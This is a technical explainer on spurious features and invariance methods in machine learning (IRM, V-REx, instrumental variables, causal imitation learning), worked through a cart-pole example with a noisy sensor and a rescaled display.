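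Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the tasks hardly tested the theory. In three tasks with large gaps between the two kinds of model, they found that many supposedly causal features had the least stable relationships with the target, which suggests mislabelled features or hidden confounders, while many non-causal features barely shifted. In their own simulation, the model with all features did better when nothing changed, and the causal model did better when the non-causal relationships reversed sign. This result follows almost directly from how they generated the data, and in Nastl and Hardt's simulations, too, causal features did better only after a strong shift. The two papers differ more on how often such shifts occur than on the theory. Machlanski and colleagues add that a causal feature may be of little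 use for prediction if its measurements are too noisy, as they are in the cart example.

### What it costs to remove a feature

When the sensor is noisy, removing the display reduces accuracy however much data the agent has. The added error can also differ between groups. In Khani and Liang's two-group example, a predictor without the group label underestimates the higher group and overestimates the lower one. The gap between the groups' average errors is 0.82 without the label and zero with it.

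Removal can do harm even without noise, as Khani and Liang (2020) showed in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*. Suppose the target is 2z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are core features that the model sees exactly. The spurious feature is z₁ + αz₂, so it adds no information. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, and therefore a target of 2 and a spurious feature of 1. Many weights fit this example, and the model picks the set with the smallest sum of squares:

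- Without the spurious feature, the weights are 2 on z₁ and 0 on z₂.
- With it, they are 1 on z₁, 0 on z₂ and 1 on the spurious feature. Since the spurious feature contains αz₂, the model in effect gives z₂ a weight of α.

The true weight on z₂ is 2. The model with the spurious feature is closer to it whenever α lies between 0 and 4, although training contained no information about z₂.

They also trained networks on three datasets. One contained photographs of celebrities, where the task was to detect lipstick and the spurious feature was whether the person wore earrings. Removing this feature lowered overall accuracy from 83.5% to 82.5%. Accuracy fell from 95% to 84% for people with both lipstick and earrings, but rose from 33% to 59% for people with only earrings. When the feature was kept, accuracy fell to 66.7% if an adversary could choose its value for each photograph.

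A compromise recovered most of the lost accuracy. The model with the spurious feature labelled 50,000 more photographs, and a second model learned from those labels without seeing the feature. The second model reached 83.2% accuracy, and changes to the earrings feature could not affect it. This method works because the core features contain everything needed to imitate the first model. It would not help the cart, because a controller that learns from display-based labels but sees only one noisy reading still cannot tell exactly where the cart is.

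### Adapting to a new scale factor

An agent that can work out the new η doesn't have to choose between the two instruments. It can regress recent sensor readings on the corresponding display readings, and the slope estimates 1/η. The slope is not attenuated, because the display is exact and the only error is in the sensor, which is the target of the regression. After n readings at well-spread positions, the mean squared error of the converted display reading is about σ²/n, whatever η is. With σ² = 1 and a hundred readings, that is 0.01, compared with 0.50 for a single sensor reading.

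Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, developed this idea for classification, where a stable feature can teach a model how to use an unstable one in a new domain without any true labels. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Learn a predictor from the stable feature in the training domains, with well-calibrated probabilities.
2. In the new domain, use it to guess a label for each example.
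3. Fit a second predictor that guesses these labels from the unstable feature alone.
4. Correct the second predictor for the known error rate of the guesses, then combine the two.

If the guesses are right 75% of the time in both classes, and 70% of the green images get the guess "class 1", the true share of class 1 among green images is (0.70 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.75 − 1) = 90%. With enough unlabelled data, this correction works even if the stable predictor is only slightly better than chance. The proof assumes that the two features are independent given the label and the domain. The sensor and the display meet the equivalent condition, because the sensor's error does not depend on the display.

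In a simulated test, the unstable feature agreed with the label 95% of the time in one training domain, 70% in the other, and 10% in the new domain. Pooled training got 9.9% of the test cases right, an invariance method 74.9%, and the adaptive method 89.2%. The best possible score was 90%. On photographs and drawings of objects, adaptation gained only about two or three percentage points.

Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, argue more broadly that invariance methods discard too much signal. They trained a network to classify each example using earlier unlabelled examples from the same domain as context. On handwriting from new writers, its accuracy rose from 78.7% without context to 87.2% after 25 examples, compared with 79.3% for pooled training. When the training sequences mixed different writers, accuracy after 25 examples was only 81.1%, so much of the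 gain came from learning about the writer. On a tumour dataset, the network reached 92.0% without context, against 68.6% for pooled training. Context added nothing, so adaptation cannot explain the gain over pooled training. Eastwood and colleagues found that all the methods they tried on this dataset performed similarly after proper tuning.

Adaptation has limits that matter more for a controller than for an image classifier. Gupta and colleagues' theoretical guarantee covers only new domains that resemble the training domains closely enough, and they warn that such a model may adapt towards a harmful spurious correlation that predicts well locally. A controller must also act while it collects its first readings, and the pole may fall before it has estimated the new unit. If the unit changes mid-run, the old readings in the window are misleading until they drop out. A longer window gives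 a more precise estimate but takes longer to reflect the change. A noisier sensor needs a longer window, so the noise that makes the display useful also delays detection of a change in its unit. If one bad action can destroy the equipment, this is a good reason not to use the display.

### Averaging and filtering

Memory can also reduce the need for the display. If the cart stands still, the average of n independent sensor readings has noise variance σ²/n. Putting this into the linear example gives the sensor a weight of

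a = 0.1 / (0.1 + σ²/n)

With σ² = 1, the weight on the averaged sensor rises from 1/11 for a single reading to 0.5 for ten and 0.91 for a hundred. With a hundred readings, the risk at η = 3 is 0.014, against 0.010 for a predictor that uses the averaged sensor alone. With ten readings, using the shortcut roughly doubles the risk at η = 3, from 0.09 to 0.19, so a short memory reduces the damage but doesn't remove the incentive to use the shortcut.

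A moving cart makes old readings out of date. The standard solution is the *Kalman filter*, which computes the exact belief state when the movement is linear and all errors are normally distributed. The belief is then a normal distribution, so the agent needs to store only an estimate and its variance P. In one dimension, with random movement of variance q per step, each step works as follows:

1. Predict: move the estimate by the known effect of the action and increase P by q.
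2. Weigh: calculate the gain K = P / (P + σ²).
3. Correct: move the estimate by K times the difference between the sensor reading and the prediction.
4. Update the uncertainty: multiply P by 1 − K.

If the cart never moves unpredictably (q = 0), this amounts to averaging. Otherwise P settles at a floor that more memory cannot lower. With σ² = 1, the floor is about 0.095 for q = 0.01, roughly what ten readings of a stationary cart achieve, and 0.27 for q = 0.1. The display therefore keeps some value for any cart that moves unpredictably.

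All of this assumes that errors at different times are independent. If each error has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, a hundred readings of a stationary cart carry less information about its position than six independent ones, and the sensor's weight in the linear example falls from 0.91 to 0.37. A constant offset, such as one caused by mounting the sensor too far to the left, never averages out. A filter can estimate a slowly varying error as another hidden variable, but only if something, such as a physical stop at a known position, distinguishes the error from movement of the cart.

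Longer memory can introduce a new shortcut. In imitation learning, an agent learns a policy from recordings of an expert. Swamy (2022), in *Causal confounds in sequential decision making*, describes a car whose sensors miss a stop sign. With memory, the agent could infer the sign from other cars slowing down. But an expert's successive actions are usually similar, so a policy with access to past actions may learn to repeat the last one. This works on the recordings, where the last action was the expert's, but on the road the policy repeats its own early mistakes, and a car that has begun to turn may keep driving in circles. To prevent this, Swamy lets the learner act during training and compares its whole trajectories with the expert's.

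### Instrumental variables

Economists have another way to deal with unobserved disturbances. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example of airline tickets. Prices and sales rise together in the holiday season, so a program that learns from past data may conclude that higher prices increase sales. Fuel costs also move prices but are unrelated to how many people want to fly, so the changes in sales that follow changes in fuel costs reveal the real effect of price. Fuel cost is an *instrument*, a variable that is related to the input, is independent of the disturbance, and affects the outcome only through the input.

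Instruments can also undo attenuation. Suppose reward is βs and the cart has two position sensors, x₁ and x₂, with independent errors. Regressing reward on x₁ gives a slope that is too small. Using x₂ as the instrument gives

Cov(x₂, reward) / Cov(x₂, x₁) = β Var(s) / Var(s) = β

because the errors do not contribute to either covariance. The noiseless copy can take the place of the second sensor. Its scale factor appears in both covariances and cancels, so a designer can use the display to learn the correct slope without letting the agent depend on its unit later.

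However, the correct slope does not make the sensor more accurate. With σ² = 1 and β = 1, multiplying a single reading by the true slope of 1 gives a mean squared error of 1, twice the error of the attenuated slope of 1/2. The method recovers how reward depends on the true position, which helps an agent that also has a good position estimate, for example from a filter.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) uses earlier states as instruments when noise persists over time. The expert's recorded actions include a lasting disturbance, as when a pilot tries to fly a quadcopter straight in a steady wind. In the paper's model, the recorded action is the expert's intended action plus the current disturbance u_t and the previous one, u_{t−1}. The previous disturbance has also pushed the aircraft, so it affects both the learner's input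 (the state) and its target (the recorded action).

In a one-dimensional version, the state is the aircraft's distance from the intended line, each action moves the aircraft by an amount equal to the action, and the expert always tries to correct half the distance. The disturbances are independent with variance 1. Plain regression of actions on states, known as *behavioural cloning*, then gives a correction of only a quarter of the distance, because an aircraft that has drifted left tends to have a wind still pushing it left. In the same wind, the imitator's distance from the line has a variance of 8, compared with 4 for the expert.

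The state one step earlier is a valid instrument. It helps predict the current state, but the disturbance that links the current state and action had not yet occurred. Using it in the one-dimensional version recovers the correct factor of one half. Swamy and colleagues give two algorithms for the general case. DoubIL needs a simulator:

1. Train a first policy by behavioural cloning. It is biased.
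2. From each recorded state, let this policy act in the simulator to produce a new next state. The disturbance in this state is a fresh one, unrelated to the disturbance in the recording.
3. Train the final policy to predict the expert's recorded next action from the simulated next state.

ResiduIL learns only from recordings of the expert, through a game between two models. One model is trained to predict, from the earlier state, the difference between the expert's recorded next action and the learner's. The other model, the learner, adjusts its policy until the earlier state no longer helps to predict that difference.

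In a simulated lunar landing task, both methods matched the expert's intended actions more closely than behavioural cloning did. In two simulated walking tasks, they beat it on every measure and, with enough data, came close to the expert's performance. Comparing the cloned policy with the corrected one also shows in which states the disturbance has the most influence. The method weakens when disturbances last longer, because the instrument must then come from further back in time and predicts the current state less well. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (Zeng, Nie and colleagues, 2025) adds a test for finding a valid instrument when a disturbance affects several time steps. Shao also allows for variables that the expert could see but the imitator can't, which the imitator should infer from history instead of filtering out.

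In the experiments by Swamy and colleagues, the noise affects actions and the learner sees the state exactly, so their results do not directly cover a noisy position sensor. But the same reasoning applies, and an earlier sensor reading can serve as an instrument for the current one if the two are far enough apart in time that their errors are unrelated.

### Where a shortcut can enter an agent

An agent usually has several learned parts, and each can depend on the display separately. If the policy takes the display as an input, a new unit immediately changes the forces on the cart.

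The value function can use the display even when the policy does not. In *actor-critic* methods, a value function (the critic) grades the actions of the policy (the actor) during training. A designer can give the critic the display and the actor only the sensor. The finished policy does not need the critic, so a new unit does no harm unless the agent continues to learn at the new site. In that case, the critic will have the wrong position for the cart and grade actions wrongly. Agents that choose actions by comparing estimated values, as in Q-learning, lack this protection because they have no separate policy.

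An auxiliary reward predictor affects the policy less directly. Designers add one to help a network form a useful internal representation of its observations, which the policy takes as input. Predicting reward from a single observation is much like the regression in the worked example, so the representation may keep the display and lose most of the sensor reading. If so, retraining only the policy at a new site would let it learn the new unit, but it could not use the sensor reading instead, because the representation no longer contains that information. Changing only the display can show which part is responsible if the experimenter records the estimated value and the predicted reward as well as the force.

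## Theory of invariance methods: what they guarantee and what noise does to the guarantees

Pooled training hides how the display's behaviour differs between sites. Invariance methods keep the sites separate during training and penalise or rule out any predictor whose relationship to the target changes from one site to another. Under certain assumptions, a relationship that holds at a few training sites must also hold at new ones. Most of the proofs assume that the agent observes the causes of the target exactly, which is not true when its sensor is noisy.

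### Mechanisms that stay fixed

If domains differ only through interventions on the inputs, the equation that produces the target from its direct causes is the same in every domain, and so are the coefficients of a regression on those causes. If the regression includes effects of the target, its coefficients usually change between domains.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a chain of three variables. The cause X₁ has variance v, the target Y is X₁ plus a disturbance of variance v, and the effect X₂ is Y plus a disturbance of variance 1. One domain has v = 10 and another has v = 20. A regression on X₁ alone has a coefficient of 1 in both domains. A regression on both inputs gives X₂ a weight of v/(v + 1), which is 0.91 in the first domain and 0.95 in the second, and gives X₁ the remaining 0.09 or 0.05. Training on the pooled data gives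 weights in between, and the error is unbounded if X₂ can take any value in a new domain. A prediction that uses no inputs is also invariant, so a useful method has to select for both invariance and low error.

Invariant causal prediction (ICP), which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced in 2016, is a statistical test for invariance. For every subset of the inputs, ICP fits a linear regression and checks whether the residuals, the differences between target and prediction, have the same distribution in every domain. It returns only the inputs shared by all the subsets that pass. These are the direct causes if there are enough different interventions; otherwise ICP returns a shorter list or nothing. The number of subsets doubles with each additional input, and the inputs have to be meaningful variables, which camera pixels are not. Arjovsky and colleagues note that ICP would reject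 even the true cause in their example, because the target's own disturbance changes size between domains.

ICP would return no inputs if the target were the cart's position. The position has the same distribution at every site, so the empty subset passes the test, and the intersection of all passing subsets is therefore empty. This is causally correct, since neither instrument moves the cart, but it does not help a controller that has to work from its instruments.

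### One predictor that is optimal in every domain

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues propose, drops the search over subsets. It splits the predictor into a representation Φ, which transforms the inputs, and a final predictor w, which works from the transformed inputs. The objective is

minimise the sum over domains of Rₑ(w∘Φ), subject to: w is the best final predictor on top of Φ in every training domain e

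where Rₑ is the risk in domain e. With squared error, the constraint means that the average value of the target, given the representation, is the same in every domain. The spread around that average may differ, so IRM accepts the true cause in the example above.

The constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own for each domain, which makes the objective hard to solve. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes w at the number 1 and adds a penalty:

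minimise over Φ the sum over domains of Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²

The slope shows whether multiplying the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the risk in that domain. If it would, the predictor is not optimal there. For linear predictors and convex losses, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that checking this single number is equivalent to checking a linear w of any size (Theorem 4).

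Their main guarantee, Theorem 9, concerns linear problems. The target is a fixed linear function of some variables Z₁, plus a disturbance independent of Z₁. The inputs are a linear mixture of Z₁ and other variables Z₂, which may correlate with the disturbance in any way. Invariance across the training domains then implies invariance across all domains, if two conditions hold:

- A linear map can recover Z₁ exactly from the inputs.
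- There are more than d − r + d/r sufficiently different training domains, where d is the number of inputs and r is the rank of Φ, roughly the number of separate quantities it keeps.

For two instruments and a representation with one output, the formula gives 3, so the theorem requires at least four sites. Arjovsky and colleagues call this requirement pessimistic because two domains were often enough in their experiments. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear problems.

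### Equal risks

Risk extrapolation compares only the risks themselves. The version called V-REx, from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, minimises

average risk over the training domains + β × variance of the risks

(The original formula uses the sum of the risks instead of the average, which only rescales β.) With β = 0, the formula reduces to pooled training. As β grows, training puts more weight on making the risks equal, even when that means a higher risk in the easiest domain.

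The method relies on the fact that risk is linear in the data distribution. Suppose a digit's colour agrees with its label 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in another, and everything else is the same. The distribution with 10% agreement equals eight times the first distribution minus seven times the second, so a predictor with equal risks at 80% and 90% has the same risk at 10%, even though the correlation has reversed. This reasoning does not extend to a changed unit on the cart's display, because no weighted sum of the data from η = 1 and η = 2 produces data in which the display shows three times the position.

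The paper's Theorem 1 states when equal risks lead to the causal coefficients in a linear model. It makes these assumptions:

- All direct causes of the target are among the inputs.
- The domains differ by interventions on the inputs, and not on the target.
- The unavoidable part of the error is the same for every value of the inputs.
- For each input, there are domains that set it to three different fixed values.

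The proof explains the number three:

1. Suppose the predictor gives some inputs the wrong weight. Among these, take the one furthest downstream in the causal graph, so that setting it does not alter the others.
2. In a domain that sets this input to x, the prediction error contains the term αx, where α is the error in its weight.
3. Equating the risk in this domain with the risk in undisturbed data gives a quadratic equation in x, which has at most two solutions.
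4. With three different values of x, at least one risk differs from the undisturbed risk, unless α is zero.

A second theorem does not assume linearity, but it requires equal risks across every possible intervention on the inputs. It therefore describes an ideal case and does not establish how many domains are needed in practice.

### From predictors to policies

A policy needs more than the direct causes of reward, because variables such as the cart's velocity affect later rewards. Theorem 1 of *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* identifies a sufficient set of variables for a family of environments with the same hidden states, transitions and rewards but different observations. The set contains the variables that determine reward and all their causal ancestors, meaning everything that influences them through any number of earlier steps. An agent can discard all other variables without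 loss in any domain, because any two observations that agree on the set have, for every action, the same expected reward and the same probabilities of leading to each group of equivalent observations.

The theorem shows that the causal ancestors are sufficient, assuming that each observation identifies the state, that the variables at the next step are independent of each other given the current ones, and that each domain intervenes on a single observed variable. Finding the ancestors from data also requires training interventions varied enough for ICP to distinguish causes from other variables.

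The same paper bounds the damage from a learned representation that is only approximately right. If the learned model's reward error is at most J_R and its transition error at most J_D, the error in a policy's estimated value is at most

(J_R + γ L J_D) / (1 − γ)

where L limits how quickly the value can change between neighbouring states. With γ = 0.99 the denominator multiplies the errors by 100. Both are worst-case errors over all observations and actions, so a low average error is no guarantee.

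Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, apply the IRM constraint directly to actions. They look for a representation on which one policy is optimal in every training domain, and among such solutions they maximise total return. To find one, they adapt a game from *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020):

1. The algorithm creates a separate policy for each domain.
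2. The agent acts according to the average of these policies.
3. The algorithm updates each domain's policy in turn, to increase the return of the average in that domain while the other policies stay fixed.
4. A solution is a Nash equilibrium, where no change to a single domain's policy would improve the average policy's return in that domain.

Under mild technical conditions, the equilibria are exactly the invariant policies, provided that the training domains leave the best actions unchanged. Sonar and colleagues leave guarantees for new domains to future work. In one of their test problems, which resembles the cart's display, part of the observation contains the full state exactly, and another part contains exact linear functions of the state that differ between domains. Because the stable part has no noise, a policy can ignore the other part without performing worse.

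### What sensor noise does to the assumptions

The reward depends on the cart's position, but the inputs contain only two effects of that position, the sensor reading and the display. This violates risk extrapolation's assumption that the inputs include all causes, so its Theorem 1 no longer determines which predictor the equal-risk condition selects. Three interventions on every input would not fix this, because intervening on the sensor would replace its reading with a fixed number unrelated to the cart's position. The only linear predictor with equal risks over all such interventions gives both the sensor and the display a weight of zero. In the planted-feature problem, the domains intervene only on the display, which leaves the sensor usable but does not meet the theorem's conditions.

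Sensor noise also breaks the block MDP theorem's assumption that each observation identifies the state. The paper notes that learning a value function may then be ill-posed, because the same observation can belong to states with different values.

Theorem 9 of IRM is less fragile. It does not apply if Z₁ is the position, because no linear map can extract the exact position from s + ε and ηs without knowing η, but it can apply if Z₁ is the sensor reading. When positions and errors are normally distributed with variance 1, the position equals half the reading plus a remainder that is independent of the reading. The agent receives the reading exactly, and the display serves as Z₂ because it carries information about the remainder. With enough sites, the theorem then applies to the cart, but the coefficient it guarantees is the attenuated 0.5, whereas the true position has an effect of 1.

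This solution depends on the distribution of positions. With σ² = 1, the attenuated coefficient is 0.5 when the position's variance is 1 and 0.8 when it is 4. If the cart ranges more widely at one site than at another, the relationship between sensor reading and position differs between the sites, even if the sensor works the same way at both. Unequal sensor noise has the same effect. With Var(s) = 1, the coefficient falls from 0.5 to 0.2 if σ² rises from 1 to 4.

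A theory of *contextual bandits* treats this kind of hidden variable explicitly. A contextual bandit is a reinforcement learning problem with a single step. The agent sees some inputs, chooses an action and receives a reward. *Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a hidden variable U raises the reward of one action and lowers the reward of the other. The agent sees γU plus noise, where γ depends on the domain, much like the scale factor of the display. If γ is 1 in training and −1 in a new domain, an agent that relies on this input will choose the wrong action in the new domain. Another input affects reward in the same way in every domain.

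Saengkyongam and colleagues define a set of inputs as invariant if, once the agent knows their values and bases its actions only on them, the identity of the domain gives no further information about the reward. They prove three results:

- If no relevant variable is hidden, pooled training already gives the policy with the best worst-case reward, so invariance adds nothing.
- If an invariant set exists, the best policy based on such a set does at least as well in every domain as any policy that always takes the same action.
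- This policy also has the best worst-case reward of all policies, if every hidden variable directly affects reward and if, for every domain, there is another with the same distribution of inputs in which the unstable inputs carry no information about the hidden variables.

They also assume that any invariance in the observed domains extends to new ones, which requires the observed domains to be varied enough.

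The first result does not cover the cart, because sensor noise makes the position a hidden variable. The sensor reading forms an invariant set as long as the sites differ only in the display. If the sites also differ in how the cart's positions are distributed, no invariant set remains, because the site's identity then helps predict the position even when the agent knows the reading. The condition for worst-case optimality agrees with the earlier decision-theoretic result about a display that might stop carrying information.

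A test on past data can miss an invariant set. If the policy that collected the data used the display, then the site affected the actions and through them the rewards, so the sensor reading may look unstable when it is not. To address this, Saengkyongam and colleagues resample the data to imitate a policy that uses only the inputs under test, and then check for invariance.

In reinforcement learning, the distribution of positions also depends on the agent's policy. As training proceeds and the cart stays closer to the centre, Var(s) might fall from 1 to 0.25, and the best coefficient would then fall from 0.5 to 0.2. Tomar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Invariant State Abstractions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use such changes by treating each policy as a separate domain. They predict each state variable from its direct causes at the previous step, a relationship that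 holds under any policy. They assume that the agent sees the full state, but with noisy readings, a change of policy would alter the best coefficients even if the inputs were readings of the direct causes.

### The penalties on the linear example

The numbers in this part are a calculation for the cart's linear example. They do not come from an experiment. The predictor is again a times the sensor reading plus b times the display, σ² is 1, and the position has variance 1 at every site. The risk at a site is

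R(η) = (1 − a − bη)² + a²

Pooled training on η = 1 and η = 2 gives risks of 0.14 and 0.04. The two risks are exactly equal only if b is zero or if the display leads to errors of equal size and opposite sign at the two sites, which requires b = 2(1 − a)/3. The second option allows a much lower average risk, at best 0.10 at both sites, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.6. At η = 3, this solution has a risk of 0.82, compared with 0.54 after pooled training. With two sites, then, the V-REx penalty slightly increases the weight on the display and increases the error at the new site.

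A third training site changes this because, for a given predictor, R(η) is quadratic in η and cannot take the same value at three different points unless b is zero. The best remaining predictor has a = 0.5 and b = 0, with a risk of 0.50 everywhere. One of Theorem 1's assumptions fails here, but the reasoning in its proof still works because the sensor and the distribution of positions are the same at every site.

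Ignoring the display raises the average training risk considerably. With η = 1, 2 and 3, pooled training would achieve an average risk of 0.125. A finite penalty may therefore be too weak to outweigh the benefit of using the display. For these η values, the predictor that minimises the V-REx objective still relies substantially on the display until β reaches about 340, where it jumps to one close to the sensor-only predictor.

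The IRMv1 condition selects different predictors. Its slope is zero at a site when

(a + bη)(1 − a − bη) = a²

For η = 1 and η = 2 together, the solutions other than zero weights are (a, b) = (0.5, 0) and (−0.4, 0.6). In the second solution, the negative weight on the sensor adds just enough noise to the output to make a final multiplier of 1 optimal at both sites. Both solutions have an average risk of 0.5, so they tie under the IRM objective. The tie depends on the noise level, because the sensor-only solution has an average risk of σ²/(1 + σ²), while solutions that use the display have an average risk of 0.5 at any noise level. When σ² is above 1, the IRM objective is therefore lower for solutions that use the display.

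The second solution also meets the original IRM condition, so this failure does not come from the simplification in IRMv1. Because all the variables are normally distributed, the average position given that solution's output equals the output at both sites. A third value of η rules the solution out, for the same reason as in the V-REx calculation.

The game has a different solution when the representation simply passes on the inputs, as it does in most of the experiments by Sonar and colleagues. If prediction accuracy replaces return and each of the two sites has its own pair of weights, the site with η = 1 does best with an average weight of 1 on the display, and the site with η = 2 does best with 0.5. No weights satisfy both, so without a limit on their size, the updates push the two sets of weights further and further apart. With a sufficiently large limit, the only equilibrium has an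 average of a = 0 and b = 0.5, which uses the display alone. If the two displays ran in opposite directions, with η = 1 and η = −1, the equilibrium would be a = 0.5 and b = 0.

| Solution with training sites η = 1 and 2 | a | b | Risk at η = 1 | Risk at η = 2 | Risk at η = 3 | Risk at η = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 3.31 |
| Equal risks | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 4.42 |
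| IRM, using the display | −0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 2.72 |
| IRM, sensor only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Game with limited weights | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

Some solutions that use the display do better than the sensor at η = 3, but only because of where their errors happen to cross zero. At η = 5 all of them do much worse than always guessing the centre, which has a risk of 1. Each kind of penalty also rules out the wrong solutions that the other allows. At any solution of the IRM condition the risk equals 1 − a − bη, so also requiring equal risks forces b to be zero, even with only two sites.

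### When the cart's range also changes

The remedy of adding a third site relies on positions having the same distribution at every site. Suppose the position has variance 1 at the site with η = 1 and variance 4 at the site with η = 2, while σ² stays at 1. The best sensor-only coefficients are now 0.5 and 0.8, so the only sensor-only predictor that meets the IRM condition is the one that always predicts zero. Some predictors that use the display also meet it, because a mixture of the two instruments can cancel the change in the sensor's coefficient. The one with the lowest average risk, 0.26, has weights of about 0.46 on the sensor and 0.24 on the display. Enforcing strict invariance here therefore favours using the spurious feature. With more sites of this kind, usually only the zero predictor would meet the condition.

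Requiring equal risks across sites gives a different predictor. The risk at a site is now Var(s)(1 − a − bη)² + a², and with enough varied sites it is constant only if a = 1 and b = 0. The predictor then outputs the raw sensor reading, without the shrinkage that attenuation requires. Its risk is 1 at every site, whatever the cart's range or the display's unit. At a site where the position has variance 1, that is no better than always guessing the centre.

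Unequal sensor noise is a separate problem for V-REx. If the noise variance σ² is 1 at one site and 4 at another, and the position has variance 1 at both, a sensor weight of 0.5 gives risks of 0.5 and 1.25. A predictor that uses only the sensor has equal risks at both sites only if its sensor weight is zero. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* acknowledges more generally that the method cannot distinguish a poor fit from noise that no predictor could remove, so it may make predictions equally bad everywhere. IRM handles extra noise in the target better, but extra noise in the sensor changes the coefficient that IRM needs to be constant.

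### Theoretical criticisms of IRM

The extra solution with a negative sensor weight is a small case of a more general problem. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies classification with two groups of features. The invariant features have the same distribution for each class in every domain, while the averages of the environmental features differ between domains. When the inputs are a linear mixture of both, minimizing the IRM objective recovers the invariant predictor if there are more training domains than environmental features. Otherwise, some mixture of the environmental features has the same best coefficient in every training domain. A predictor that adds this mixture satisfies the IRM constraint and has a lower risk than the invariant predictor, so it scores better on the IRM objective. Sometimes even a predictor that uses only environmental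 features scores better than the invariant one.

The cart has only one environmental feature, so two sites would meet this count, yet the calculation with two sites found a second solution. The count applies to a model in which the averages of features shift, whereas here the display's scale changes. In both cases, having only a few domains allows mixtures that appear invariant but are not.

Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a nonlinear predictor that uses only the invariant features on inputs close to the bulk of the training data. On all other inputs, which make up a tiny fraction of the training data, it behaves like a predictor trained on the pooled data. Its IRM penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of environmental features grows, so ordinary amounts of data would not reveal the problem. In a domain far enough from the training domains, almost every input falls outside the region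 where the predictor uses only the invariant features. If the correlations reverse there strongly enough, the predictor is wrong on nearly all inputs.

The construction also works against V-REx, because the risks in the training domains can differ only on the rare inputs. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that, in the linear case, V-REx can prefer environmental features if their variance is the same in every domain and there are too few domains.

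Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that the version of IRM with a linear final predictor, which IRMv1 approximates, can do worse than pooled training. Their example has just two binary features, modelled on the coloured digits. The shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every domain. The colour disagrees 20% of the time in one training domain, 25% in the other and 90% in the test domain. With labels of 1 and −1 and half the squared error as the loss, the test loss is 0.18 for the full IRM objective, 0.28 for pooled training and 0.38 for the linear version.

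The linear version of IRM accepts this predictor because it checks only whether rescaling all predictions would help. When shape and colour both point to label 1, the correct average label is 0.95 in one training domain and 0.93 in the other, and the learned predictor gives 0.96. When the shape points to 1 and the colour to −1, the correct values are 0.38 and 0.50, and the predictor gives 0.29. The predictor is overconfident in the first case and underconfident in the second, and the two errors cancel in the rescaling test. The full IRM condition would reject this predictor because it compares the average labels across domains separately for each output. Kamath and colleagues prove that the linear version can fail in this way even with infinitely many training domains.

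Several predictors may be truly invariant, and the one with the lowest training loss may do worse than another in new domains. Also, a relationship that is identical in two domains will look slightly different in finite samples from them, so an exact invariance constraint may reject the right predictor.

Kamath and colleagues note that the nonlinear construction of Rosenfeld and colleagues relies on domains that barely overlap, which lets a representation memorise the training domains. They cite an argument by Ahuja, Wang and colleagues that IRM can improve on pooled training only when the domains overlap substantially. Sensor noise helps by increasing the overlap. With an exact sensor, the pairs of sensor and display values at each site lie on a different straight line, so a network could recognise the site from almost any single pair. With noise, the pairs from every site spread over the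 whole plane.

Another response is to reverse IRM's condition. IRM requires the average target for a given output to be the same across domains, but one can instead require the same distribution of outputs for a given target, an approach that Rosenfeld and colleagues list among the older methods. For the cart, the output at a known position s has mean (a + bη)s and variance a²σ². Requiring these to be equal at two sites is enough to force b to zero, even if the cart's range changes. However, the method needs the true position as a training target, and reward alone may not reveal it. The method also suits problems in which the target causes the inputs. If an input instead causes the target and its spread differs between domains, the reversed condition would reject that input even though it is a valid cause.

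*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) develops a "reciprocal twin" of IRM. In one regression test, the twin had a risk of 0.46, the same as an ideal predictor. The better of two IRMv1 variants had a risk of 0.62, and the other had a risk of 1.00 in both training and test.

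## Experiments with planted spurious features: testing invariance methods

In the linear example, equalising the risks at two sites did not stop the predictor from using the display, and it increased the error at η = 3. But in an experiment with neural networks and simulated robots that used the same scale factors, agents trained with risk extrapolation (REx) earned more reward in the new domain than agents trained on pooled data.

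### The risk extrapolation experiment

Krueger and colleagues took tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and changed only what the agent observes. The agent received (s + ε, ηs′), where s + ε is the state with added noise and s′ is a copy of one or two numbers from the state. The scale η was 1 and 2 in the training domains and 3 in the test domain. The physics and rewards stayed the same, so the underlying task was no harder at test.

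The agent used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an actor-critic algorithm that learns from stored experience and rewards the policy for staying partly random. An auxiliary predictor forecast the next three rewards from the observation and the next three actions. The experiment's description does not specify which of the agent's losses served as the risks that REx equalises, although the reward predictor's loss is the natural candidate.

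REx and IRM each need a penalty weight and a time at which to raise the penalty to that weight. Krueger and colleagues chose both on the cart-pole swing-up task:

- They tried weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10.
- They tried raising the penalty after 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 iterations.
- They settled on a weight of 1 and 10,000 iterations.

They kept these settings for two other tasks, with ten runs each. In walker_walk, a two-legged figure has to walk, and in finger_spin, a jointed finger has to keep an object spinning. Because the settings came from a different task, these results are less likely to reflect lucky tuning.

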